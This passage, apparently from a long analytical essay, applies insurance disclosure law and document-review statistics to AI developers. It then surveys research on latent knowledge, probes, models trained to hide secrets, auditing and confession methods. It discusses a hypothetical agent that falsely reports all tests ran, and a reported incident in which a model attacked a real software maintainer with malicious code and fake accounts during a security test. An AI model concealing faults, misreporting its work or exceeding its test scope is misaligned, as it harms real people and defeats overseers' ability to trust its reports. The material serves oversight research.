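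An insured lost on the same issue in *Cometsambre v Lloyd's*, which the Commercial Court decided on 21 July 2026. Cometsambre, a Belgian scrap metal dealer, had liability insurance for the ships it chartered. According to CMS's *Commercial Court upholds avoidance of insurance policy for failure to disclose*, the company had five fires between May 2020 and October 2021, three on ships and two in scrap waiting on the quay. It renewed the policy in 2022 without mentioning them. That June, another fire on a chartered ship led to a large claim.

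Cometsambre said that at least one of the quayside fires had not been known to anyone whose knowledge counted. The court held that a reasonable search would at least have revealed a fire at the company's own premises that the fire brigade attended, but Mills & Reeve's *Duty of fair presentation* (2026) describes the finding as covering all the fires. The insurer was entitled to treat the policy as if it had never existed. Hill Dickinson's *Breach of duty of fair presentation of risk leads to avoidance* (2026) explains that the insurer had to return the premium because the breach was neither deliberate nor reckless.

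The criminal charges in *Delos* concerned a lawyer's private affairs and had little to do with ships. The fires in *Cometsambre* happened at the insured's own business, involved the danger it was insuring against, and were hard for the people on site to miss. Version A of the test-log case is closer to *Cometsambre* because the log is in the developer's own systems and concerns the tests that the safety statement describes. The developer's best answer is probably that it cannot have a person read every log file if its agents produce millions a week. Somebody must then decide how much checking is enough.

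### Putting numbers on a search

Courts have dealt with this problem in litigation, where each side may have to search millions of emails for relevant documents that the other side has requested. This is not a disclosure duty in the strict sense, because the documents are requested, but the parties still need to agree on how thorough the search must be. They have used statistics to do this.

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012) appears to be the first judicial approval of software for this purpose. The case, before New York magistrate judge Andrew Peck, was a sex discrimination claim by five women against an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL. It involved about three million electronic documents. The parties had agreed that MSL could use the software, but disagreed about how.

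Under the plan that Peck accepted, senior lawyers would read a set of documents and mark each one as relevant or not. The software would learn from their decisions and give every other document a score from 0 to 100. The lawyers would then correct the software over seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents each time. Finally, they would read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had rejected, to check for any that were highly relevant. MSL also agreed to show the other side the non-privileged documents it had checked, including the irrelevant ones.

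The number 2,399 comes from a standard formula. To estimate a percentage to within two points either way, with 95% confidence, a reviewer needs at most 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401 documents. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.25 is the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant. Correcting for a collection of three million documents reduces the figure to 2,399. The figure for thirty million would be almost the same.

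MSL wanted to stop after reviewing the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, which would have cost $200,000 at $5 each. Peck refused to approve this in advance because nobody knew how many important documents would be left below the cut-off. He said that proportionality "requires consideration of results as well as costs". He also told the parties that the search was "not going to be perfect", and that the aim was to do significantly better than the alternatives at much lower cost. An English court approved similar software in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* in 2016.

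Lawyers can also use a sample of the rejected documents to estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Suppose the software selects 100,000 of the three million documents, and lawyers confirm that 80,000 of those are relevant. They then read 2,399 of the 2.9 million rejected documents and find twelve relevant ones.

- Twelve out of 2,399 is 0.5%, which suggests that the software missed about 14,500 relevant documents.
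- The estimated hit rate is therefore 80,000 ÷ 94,500, or about 85%.
- Because twelve is a small number, the estimate is rough. With 95% confidence, the number missed is between about 7,500 and 25,000, so the hit rate is between about 76% and 91%.

The calculation does not determine whether 85% is good enough, but it gives the judge and the parties a definite figure to argue about. It is less useful when the outcome depends on one document. In a lawsuit, relevant emails often repeat each other, so missing 15% of them may do little harm, but an insurer or a regulator may need the one report that describes the fault.

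The same arithmetic applies to the test-log case. If the developer checks a random 20 of the 400 tests against the log, the chance of finding at least one of the twelve skipped tests is about 46%. With 100 tests, it rises to 97%. But counting the completed tests in the log would expose the gap every time, and a computer could do that in seconds for every log the developer has, so the argument about volume is rather weak in version A. Sampling becomes important when each check takes a lot of work, for example if an expert has to read a long transcript to tell whether a test worked properly.

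### If the person asked would have lied

A reasonable search can fail to reveal a fault. Suppose the bakery owner asks the foreman whether anything is wrong with the ovens, and the foreman, who damaged the cable himself, says no. It is unclear whether the Act treats the owner as knowing what an honest foreman would have said.

The Court of Appeal raised this problem in *Delos* and left it open. Section 4(6) refers to what "should reasonably have been revealed", and Males thought this language might suggest a purely objective question, regardless of what the enquiries would in fact have revealed. On this "should" reading, the owner ought to know about the cable, but on a "would" reading the owner ought to know only what the enquiries would actually have produced, which here is nothing.

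Males was uneasy about the "should" reading because an insured could do everything the Act required and still lose its cover, which he said "might be thought to be unfair" and contrary to the Act's purpose. These remarks are more tentative than the provisional view Duncan Cotterill takes them to be, since the court did not need to decide the point and the trial judge had not made all the findings of fact that it might require. The answer will also matter in New Zealand, whose Contracts of Insurance Act 2024 copies the wording.

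The drafting history does not settle the question. As Males noted, the Commissions used "would" and "should reasonably" interchangeably in their report, apparently without considering the difference. But they did say that an insured should not have constructive knowledge of information it "could not reasonably have" discovered, such as information that someone would have withheld through negligence or fraud. They relied on a 1960 case, *Australia & New Zealand Bank v Colonial & Eagle Wharves*, in which the board's enquiries would have uncovered the truth only if an employee had admitted his own negligence.

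This is one reason the Commissions wanted to keep attribution separate from enquiry. If the foreman's knowledge counted as the bakery's, the bakery would be treated as knowing about the cable however well he hid it. But if the bakery only has to ask him, it does not have constructive knowledge of anything he would have concealed when asked.

The two readings are closer than they first appear. "Should reasonably have been revealed" can mean what a sensible person would expect the search to reveal, and sensible people do not expect employees to confess. The explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* support this interpretation, since they refer to information that "could reasonably be expected to be revealed". On this interpretation, even the "should" reading excuses the bakery owner. The two readings give different results when the search fails unexpectedly, for example because a foreman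 with nothing to hide misunderstands the question. They also differ when a guilty foreman would, unusually, have confessed, in which case the "would" reading counts against an owner who never asked.

The "should" reading fits the words of the Act better, and under it the insurer does not have to prove what somebody would have said in a conversation that never took place. It also stops a company from benefiting from its staff's dishonesty. But it penalises the owner for not disclosing something that a sensible enquiry had failed to uncover. The Commissions' view seems right for deliberate concealment, because an insurer that wants protection against lying foremen can charge for the risk, while the owner has already done what a careful owner would do.

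The notes contrast the careless servant with an "agent to know", an employee with a duty to pass the relevant information on to their employer. What that employee knows may well count as something the employer ought to know. If the bakery had appointed the foreman specifically to inspect the ovens and report faults, the owner would find it harder to rely on the foreman's silence.

### When a model conceals the answer

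Now suppose the developer asks its agent whether all 400 tests ran. The agent had registered the configuration fault but answers yes. On the "would" reading, the developer is not taken to know about the skipped tests, because its question did not reveal them. On the strictest form of the "should" reading, it is, because a truthful answer would have revealed them.

If an employee's false answer can excuse the employer under the Commissions' exception for fraud, a model's false answer should be able to excuse the developer. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit fraud, but the Commissions gave fraud and negligence only as examples of why information might be impossible to discover by reasonable means. Information can be impossible to discover even when its source has no guilty mind.

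The regulator could reply that the agent resembles an "agent to know", because the developer gave it the job of running the tests and reporting the results, and relied on it instead of a human tester. Strictly, the comparison fails because software cannot owe a duty to communicate, but the reason behind the rule still applies. Whoever chooses the reporter should bear the risk that it fails to report. That reason is stronger for a developer that trained the agent itself than for an employer who hired someone.

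This dispute may matter less in practice for models than for people. If an employee lies about something only they witnessed, the employer may have no other way to find out, but a developer can compare the agent's answer with the log, run the tests again or try to examine the activations. Section 4(6) covers searches "by any other means", so a false answer from the agent does not show that the whole search would have failed. In version A, the developer would see immediately from the log that the answer was false.

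How much a developer should expect to learn by asking a model also depends on the model's record. The rule that people do not confess to negligence is based on experience of human beings, and there is no reason to assume it holds for language models. A developer can test whether it does by giving the model tasks that go wrong and asking about them afterwards. If the model often conceals its mistakes, simply asking it is not a reasonable search, just as it would not be reasonable to rely on a foreman who had lied about the last three faults.

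Models also make the "would" reading easier to apply. A court can only guess what Bairactaris would have said if asked. But a developer that has kept the model and a full record of the agent's work can restore the agent to the same position and ask it the question a hundred times. Suppose 70 of the answers mention the skipped tests. In a civil case, where a fact need only be more likely than not, that would be good evidence that asking would have revealed them. If a vaguer question gets only 20 such answers, the case depends on which wording a reasonable developer would have used. Bairactaris, too, would probably have answered the direct question and might not have answered the general one.

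### Whether activations are available information

In version B, no log contradicts the agent, and the only trace of the fault is in the agent's activations. Section 4(6) covers the activations only if they are "information available to the insured". Under section 4(7), that includes information "held within the insured's organisation".

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes any input. Training ended before the safety tests began, so the weights contain no evidence that twelve of those tests did not run. The activations can contain such evidence, because the model computes them as it works. Software normally discards them straight away, but a developer that has the weights and an exact copy of the text the agent processed can usually compute them again. However, someone could also simply read that text, which may contain the clue to the fault. The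 activations are most useful when the clues are too scattered for a reader to notice, or when the developer saved the activations but lost the text.

There is a good argument that saved activations are available information. The Commissions expected a search to include computer records, and according to a Scottish Law Commission document on the same reforms, corporate knowledge may be "located in IT systems". The Act does not restrict the search to documents that people can read unaided. A company with an encrypted file and its key could hardly claim that the contents were unavailable because the file was unreadable until decrypted. If activations never counted, a developer would have no duty to examine the one record of what its agent had registered, even if doing so became easy and reliable.

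The argument against is that the developer holds the activations without holding any information about the tests. An X-ray would show a crack inside a steel beam, but we would not normally say that the beam's owner had information about the crack before the X-ray produced it. Section 4(6) requires a search of information, and if it also required companies to examine their property, the bakery owner might have to open up the walls before every renewal. The comparison with an encrypted file is also imperfect, because a key recovers exactly what somebody wrote in the file, and no key does this for activations. A developer might instead use a probe, a small classifier trained to estimate a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true, but its estimate may be wrong.

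The beam comparison is the stronger of the two for a model that never registered the fault, but weaker for one that did. A crack in a beam does not represent anything, whereas the agent's activations may represent the fact that twelve tests did not run, and the agent may have used that fact in deciding what to write. The developer's systems would then contain something closer to a record, although no person wrote it.

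A court could accept that activations can be information and still excuse the developer by finding that no reasonable search would have extracted the fact from them. That seems better than ruling that activations can never be information, because what counts as a reasonable search can change as tools improve or become cheaper, while a fixed ruling would excuse developers however good the tools became.

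The question is much easier for the manufacturer preparing its insurance application, because its agent probably runs on a supplier's computers. Section 4(7) covers information held by other people, but the Commissions emphasised that an insured does not have unlimited access to its agents' records. The activations are therefore unavailable to the manufacturer in the ordinary sense. The agent's written output and log may still be available, and a reasonable search could include reading them.

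The document-review cases are encouraging for the developer in one respect. Peck wrote that he might be less interested in the science behind a vendor's "black box" than in whether it found the right documents. A court that took the same approach to a probe would need to know only how well it performed, not how it worked. But a probe's performance is harder to measure, because nobody can spot its mistakes by reading a list of activations, the way a lawyer can read a rejected email and see that the software was wrong to reject it. The developer has to test the probe on cases where it already knows the answer, for instance by deliberately causing some tests to be skipped and checking whether the probe detects this, and then assume that the probe works about as well on faults that nobody planted.

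## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

Suppose the developer's probe flags the run in version B of the test-log case. The agent may have known that twelve tests did not run, or its activations may only have contained enough information for the probe to detect this, although the agent never inferred it. Courts rarely have to define knowing a fact, because everyone has a fair idea of what it means for a person. For language models there are several definitions, which can give different answers about the same run.

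### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of getting a model to report facts it knows but does not state. The paper, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, illustrated the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond.

The vault's machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast looks good, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts they would approve.

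But people are judging only the footage. If the actions end with a thief swapping the diamond for a convincing fake, the footage still looks fine. The predictor could hardly have forecast that footage correctly without somehow accounting for the fake, so it seems natural to say that the predictor "knows" the diamond is gone. Extra cameras would help, but a clever enough plan might defeat those too.

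Christiano and colleagues considered asking the system directly. Developers would add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in cases nobody can check.

### Two reporters with the same score

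This training could produce either of two very different reporters. One is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal representation of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The translator would find the diamond's position and report which description fits. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes learning this kind of mapping as the core difficulty.

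A human simulator instead predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and answers with that. In the training cases, people understand everything that happened, so their beliefs are true. Both reporters therefore give identical answers, and training does not favor the translator.

Mistakes in the training data make this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 clips and a trick fools them in three. The human simulator reproduces their mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator answers correctly and matches only 997. Training then favours the human simulator, which will report that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would fool a person.

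Christiano and colleagues considered collecting harder examples by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage, since the operator would know which trick they had used. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a human operator could think of. The second reporter would still miss tampering based on physics no human understands. They also found a counterexample to every other way of improving the data they considered, including giving the labellers AI assistance. These worst-case arguments show that training might produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

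The test-log case is easier than the diamond case in one way. An engineer understands what a skipped test is, so the counterexamples in which the AI relies on ideas that humans lack do not apply. If the developer trains a reporter on planted faults, the labels come from people who, like the vault operator, know what happened. Faults that nobody planted remain a problem.

Some evidence also suggests that different parts of a model can calculate what is true and what somebody believes. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that an AI research system designed and ran. In one example, the model reads a prompt in which James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. The model then has to say either where the final is or where James thinks it is.

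The system switched off individual attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, in a small model, Pythia-1B. Without one head, the model's accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs fell from 86% to 34%, but it still got 71% of the factual questions right. Switching off three other heads cut its accuracy on the factual questions from 78% to 21%, while its accuracy on the belief questions rose to 100%. These results are mildly encouraging for anyone trying to tell a translator from a human simulator. But the prompt stated what James believed, whereas a human simulator has to infer what a person would believe from the evidence.

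### Three tests for knowledge

Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for saying that a reporter gave a bad answer despite knowing better: the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows the answer is wrong. They say a typical sign of that knowledge is that the model correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while denying that the event happened. This sign works well for a predictor, but an agent writing a report may not be predicting anything that would reveal what it knows.

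The literature still had no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models in 2025, according to *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which cites Fierro and colleagues (2024) on this point. Most of the proposed definitions are behavioural, representational or functional.

On a behavioural definition, a model knows a fact if it answers questions about that fact correctly, however they are worded. Anyone who can use the model can run this test. The test will miss a fact that the model withholds, and it can also credit the model with knowledge it doesn't have. For example, an agent that tends to agree with its user might say yes to "Weren't some of the tests skipped?" even after completing every test.

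On a representational definition, a model knows a fact if a probe can read the fact from its activations. A probe can detect facts that the model never states, but activations also contain a lot of information that doesn't affect what the model does. A powerful probe might do the reasoning itself, like an accountant who discovers a fraud in ledgers that a clerk copied without understanding them. Success with a simple probe is therefore better evidence that the model knows the fact. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

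On a functional definition, a model knows a fact if it uses the fact in deciding what to do. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built models that know a fact in this sense but deny knowing it. They trained one model on answers to questions about health, lifestyle and other subjects, with every answer suited to a user of the same gender. The training data never stated the user's gender, and further examples taught the model to deny knowing it.

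The trained model chose between two answers to questions where the right answer depended on the user's gender. It did about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender. Someone who relied on direct questions would conclude that the trained model did not know the user's gender, even though it was using that information to choose its answers.

A developer could use a functional test to check whether the agent knew about the skipped tests, by replaying its run with the configuration fault corrected. If the original report gives running times for only 388 tests and the new one gives them for all 400, the fault affected what the agent wrote, although the agent might have copied the times without noticing the gap. If the reports are identical, there is no functional evidence that the agent knew. That does not prove it didn't know, because people also know many things that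 don't affect what they write.

It also helps to check whether the model knows related facts, which Gekhman and colleagues left out of their definition of knowledge. They noted that a model that knows Paris is the capital of France should also know that Paris is in France. In the same way, an agent that knew twelve of 400 tests had been skipped should be able to say that there were 388 results. If it agrees that tests were skipped but still says there were 400 results, it may only be agreeing with the question.

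The functional definition seems closest to how we treat people. We say a manager who quietly works around a fault knows about it, even if they deny it, but we do not say a clerk knows everything that could be worked out from the ledgers on their desk.

### Measuring what a model knows but does not express

Gekhman and colleagues tried to measure how much more a model knows than it expresses. They looked at how a model ranks all the plausible answers to a question rather than at a single answer, which can depend on how the software chooses each word.

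The calculation starts with a score for each answer, based on some information from the model, that estimates whether the answer is correct. Every correct answer is then paired with every plausible incorrect one. The degree of knowledge, K, is:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

The full definition averages K over every wording of the question. If K is 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact according to that score. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to words in its output, while internal scores can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

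One example question is which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives scores from the model Gemma 2 9B. The generation score is the probability that the model produces the answer, and the checking score is the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Generation score | Checking score | Probe score |
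|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs.

- **Generation:** "Volvo" beats every incorrect answer except "BMW", which gives three pairs. "Volvo Buses" beats none of them, so K is 3/8, or 0.375.
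- **Checking:** "Volvo Buses" beats three incorrect answers and ties with "BMW Group", which does not count. "Volvo" beats two, so K is 5/8, or 0.625.
- **Probe:** both correct answers beat all four incorrect ones, so K is 8/8, or 1.

By this definition the model has perfect internal knowledge of who makes the B58 bus, although it would usually answer "BMW". The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but its score for "Volvo Buses" is only 0.465, which is too low to indicate confidence that the answer is correct. If a developer used the probe to accept or reject each answer separately, with a cut-off of 0.5, all six would be rejected.

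The full study used about 1,700 questions and three openly available models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions were about who someone was married to, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, or who wrote a book. Such questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers generated 1,000 answers at random, plus the one the model produced by choosing the most likely word at every step. They used another language model to grade these against the known answer, and added the known answer to the list if it was missing.

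The probe's training set contained 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each with one right and one wrong answer. It excluded any question that appeared in the test, so the probe could not have memorised the answer about the bus.

The probe gave a higher K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%. If the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, for example, a 40% gap would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Checking was always the best external score, which suggests that these models are better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one.

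In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 randomly sampled answers was correct. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Asking these models the same question hundreds more times would probably not have revealed the answer in those cases.

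A probe is not much help, however, if the correct answer is not among the candidates. When the researchers used it to choose the best of the 1,000 generated answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. A developer looking for an unexpected fault usually has no correct answer to add. The test-log case is easier, since each of the 400 tests either ran or did not, and the developer can use the probe to score both possibilities.

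The study probably does show that these models hold facts that they rarely or never express, but the size of the gap is less certain. The researchers trained the internal score on labelled examples but not the external ones, so part of the internal score's advantage may come from learning what correct answers tend to look like. They tested only three external scores, although the definition covers every possible one, and used only one wording of each question. They tested no models with more than about nine billion weights, so the gap could be different in the much larger models that developers now use as agents.

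### Four ways a model can hold information

A model learns which company made a bus in training, as general knowledge. A disclosure duty is more likely to concern something that happened during a particular task, and a model can hold that information in several ways.

| How the model holds it | Example | Closest human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in the weights | Volvo Buses makes the B58 | Something a person knows, or has forgotten but would recognise |
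| Present in the input | The test software's message to the agent includes "12 skipped" | An unread file, or a page that someone has skimmed |
| Registered during the task | The agent's activations represent the fact that twelve tests did not run | Something a person has noticed |
| Derivable with more computation | The agent has a list of 400 tests and a separate set of 388 results, and has not compared them | Something a person could work out but has not |

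A fact in a model's weights is like ordinary human knowledge if the model can state it when asked. If the model never produces the fact but ranks it first when someone else suggests it, the fact is more like a name on the tip of someone's tongue, a comparison Gekhman and colleagues make.

Information in a model's input is only partly like an unread file, because the model processes all the text in its input. The words "12 skipped" will therefore have some effect on its activations, but the effect may be too slight for the model to connect those words with the claim that every test passed. The stored log in version A is a file the developer has not read, and it may never have been in the agent's input.

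Where a model's hidden knowledge is stored affects how an investigator can find it, as the models that Cywiński and colleagues built show. The model that inferred the user's gender held that knowledge in its weights, so reading the conversation might reveal nothing unusual. Another model received a secret instruction in its prompt, written in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. Both models concealed what they were using, but an investigator could discover the second model's secret by decoding the prompt, without examining the model.

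Registered information is the closest to what a person knows while doing a job, particularly if it affects what the model does next. It can be hard to distinguish from information that is only derivable, because the agent's activations might represent two facts without representing the conclusion that follows from them, as with the two managers who knew about Tuesday's fault and Tuesday's tests.

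In that case the agent only had reason to know, like the safety manager who never compared the report with the computing bill. Counting everything an agent could derive as knowledge would be too broad. Anyone who knows the rules of chess could in principle work out the best move in any position, but nobody would say that they already know that move.

### When a model answers correctly if asked separately

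A recent incident shows how hard it can be to tell what a model had registered when it acted. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. No real-world harm resulted.

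The model's written reasoning from the time is mixed evidence of whether it knew it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the model judged that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was probably real. The model still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI as initially saying that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

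In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which reported simulated replays of the incident. They started each replay just before the model submitted the malicious code, gave it a summary of its work so far, and added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it a direct question about what it was about to do.

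With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. With all sixteen, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays where the researchers let it proceed. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that this would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

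Mythos 5 arguably knew it was attacking a real person. The information was in its input, and the model could use it to answer correctly. If an employee had read the same summary and would have given the same answer, we would probably say that the employee knew, even if they were not thinking about it when they acted.

But a model calculates its answer after receiving the question, and a question about harm may prompt it to draw a conclusion it had not drawn while working on the task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays that ended in an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model can register something without writing it down, so the other replays may still have involved such knowledge. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every step, it said more often as the task went on that the maintainer was simulated. An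 answer from one point in a task is therefore weak evidence of what the model had registered at another.

The replays show even less about what the model knew in July, because the original summary lacked the added information. Without that information, Mythos 5 usually did not say that the attack was harmful and out of scope, even when asked.

A correct answer to a separate question is good evidence that a model had reason to know something, but much weaker evidence that it actually knew it. Restoring the agent in the test-log case and questioning it could help show what a reasonable search would have found, but showing that the agent had already noticed the gap would require evidence from the original run, such as the agent's written reasoning or its activations.

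## How a model can be searched, and how much each method finds

Section 4(6) of the Insurance Act lets a discloser search "by making enquiries or by any other means", and methods of searching a language model can be divided the same way. Making an enquiry means giving the model text and reading its output. Other means involve examining the model's activations. A developer can do both, while a company that uses a supplier's agent can usually only make enquiries.

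Both kinds of search are hard to test, because researchers have to know what a model is hiding before they can tell whether a method found it. In most studies, researchers therefore plant a secret fact or habit in a model, train the model to deny it, and see whether an investigator can find it.

### Direct questions

The cheapest enquiry is to ask, for example by restoring the agent in the test-log case and asking whether all 400 tests ran.

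Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, measured how well models can report their own lies. They asked each model a question neutrally, then again under pressure, for example by giving it a public relations job in which the truth was awkward. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a possible lie and had GPT-5 remove the doubtful cases. This check changed about a quarter of the labels, which shows how hard it is to separate lying from confusion even in situations that researchers design.

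The researchers then asked the models whether they had lied. They scored the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher "lie" score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Qwen3-235B, a large model, scored 0.98 to 0.99. The smaller Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question, and the smallest models did little better than guessing. Anthropic researchers got 0.82 to 0.88 in a 2025 comparison that also asked models to judge their own statements, according to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*.

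The models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that this is because a model playing a role avoids breaking character. Another possible explanation is that the transcript contained most of the evidence, since anyone reading it could see the pressure on the model to lie. If so, a score of 0.98 is weak evidence that questioning would work in version B of the test-log case, where the transcript may contain only scattered clues.

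### Prefilled answers and varied prompts

In prefilling, an investigator writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The developer might ask the agent which tests were skipped and start its answer with "The tests that did not run were", so that a denial does not fit easily. However, a model might also invent skipped tests when there were none, so the developer would need to try the same opening on runs that it knows were complete.

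Investigators can also have the model write the user's next message. Training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it writes as the assistant, so it may reveal the secret when it writes as the user.

Cywiński and colleagues compared these methods on three kinds of secret-keeping model: the model that had information about the user's gender, the one that followed an encoded instruction, and one trained to hint at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever stating it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and was told in advance what type of secret to look for.

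Prefilling an answer and writing the user's turn each let the auditor identify the gender or the instruction more than 90% of the time, even though the models had mostly refused when the original prompts asked for the secret outright. A guess about gender would be right half the time, so the result for the encoded instruction is more impressive. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results. Neither adding random noise to the activations nor showing the models many examples of other assistants giving up secrets helped much with any of them.

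Results also depend on how well the investigator uses a method. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted habits, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and submitted ten predictions, succeeding if any of them described the habit. With ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

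Giving the investigator the option to prefill made no real difference, partly because the investigator often chose openings that the model would have written anyway. When a helper model wrote a wide variety of openings, the success rate rose to 51.6%. The best method, which reached 58.0%, used a helper in the same way but dropped the chat format, so that the model continued raw text. A developer that says it searched by prefilling has therefore said little about how good the search was.

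### Training a model to report its own faults

A developer can also train a model to answer enquiries honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model gives its normal answer and is then asked for a separate report, called a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalised in training for admitting a fault.

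OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 4.4% of cases, on average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess, not of violations alone.

Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior* puts the average probability of a confession at 74.3%. If this is the share of violations that the model admitted, the two figures are consistent when about 17% of answers break the instructions. Out of 1,000 answers, roughly 171 would contain a violation, of which the model would confess to 127 and leave 44 unreported. A developer relying on confessions would then miss about a quarter of the violations.

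OpenAI found that almost all the misses came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but it means that confessions can miss problems the model is unaware of. If the agent in the test-log case never noticed the configuration fault, it could honestly report that all 400 tests had passed.

The method is based on the idea that telling the truth is usually easier for a model than inventing a story that will satisfy the judge. The discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* includes the objection that this may stop being true as models improve. If the judge cannot check the main answer, it cannot check a confession that everything is fine either. A judge would be in that position in version B, where no log survives.

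General honesty training, which teaches a model to be truthful without a separate confession, has also helped. In the Anthropic comparison, it raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. About a third of answers were still dishonest, in settings the researchers chose because models lie in them.

Training like this may not give a model any special insight into itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict its own behaviour in one version of the experiment and the other model's in another. Predictions about a given model were equally good whichever model made them. A developer might therefore learn as much from a second model trained to predict the agent's behaviour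 as from the agent's own account, at least for this kind of question.

### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can search this text for remarks about skipped tests, or have another model read it. The search requires few resources, and because the model wrote the text during the run, later questions could not have prompted it.

If the agent wrote "twelve tests did not run" in its reasoning before reporting 400 passes, there is little doubt that it knew. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that it did not know, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Visible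 reasoning can also mislead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found examples in ordinary use where it did not reflect what had driven the model's answer.

### Probes

To build a probe for the test-log case, the developer would run the agent many times, deliberately skipping tests in half the runs, and save its activations. The developer would then fit weights that give high scores to the runs with skipped tests and low scores to the others. A trained linear probe needs so little computation that the developer could apply it to every run.

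Probes often fail on cases unlike their training examples. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* describes a lie-detection project in which all five linear probes gave significantly inverted results on at least one new dataset, so honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on faulty configuration files might also give inverted results when a crash caused the missing tests. That would be worse than no probe, because a low score would reassure the developer.

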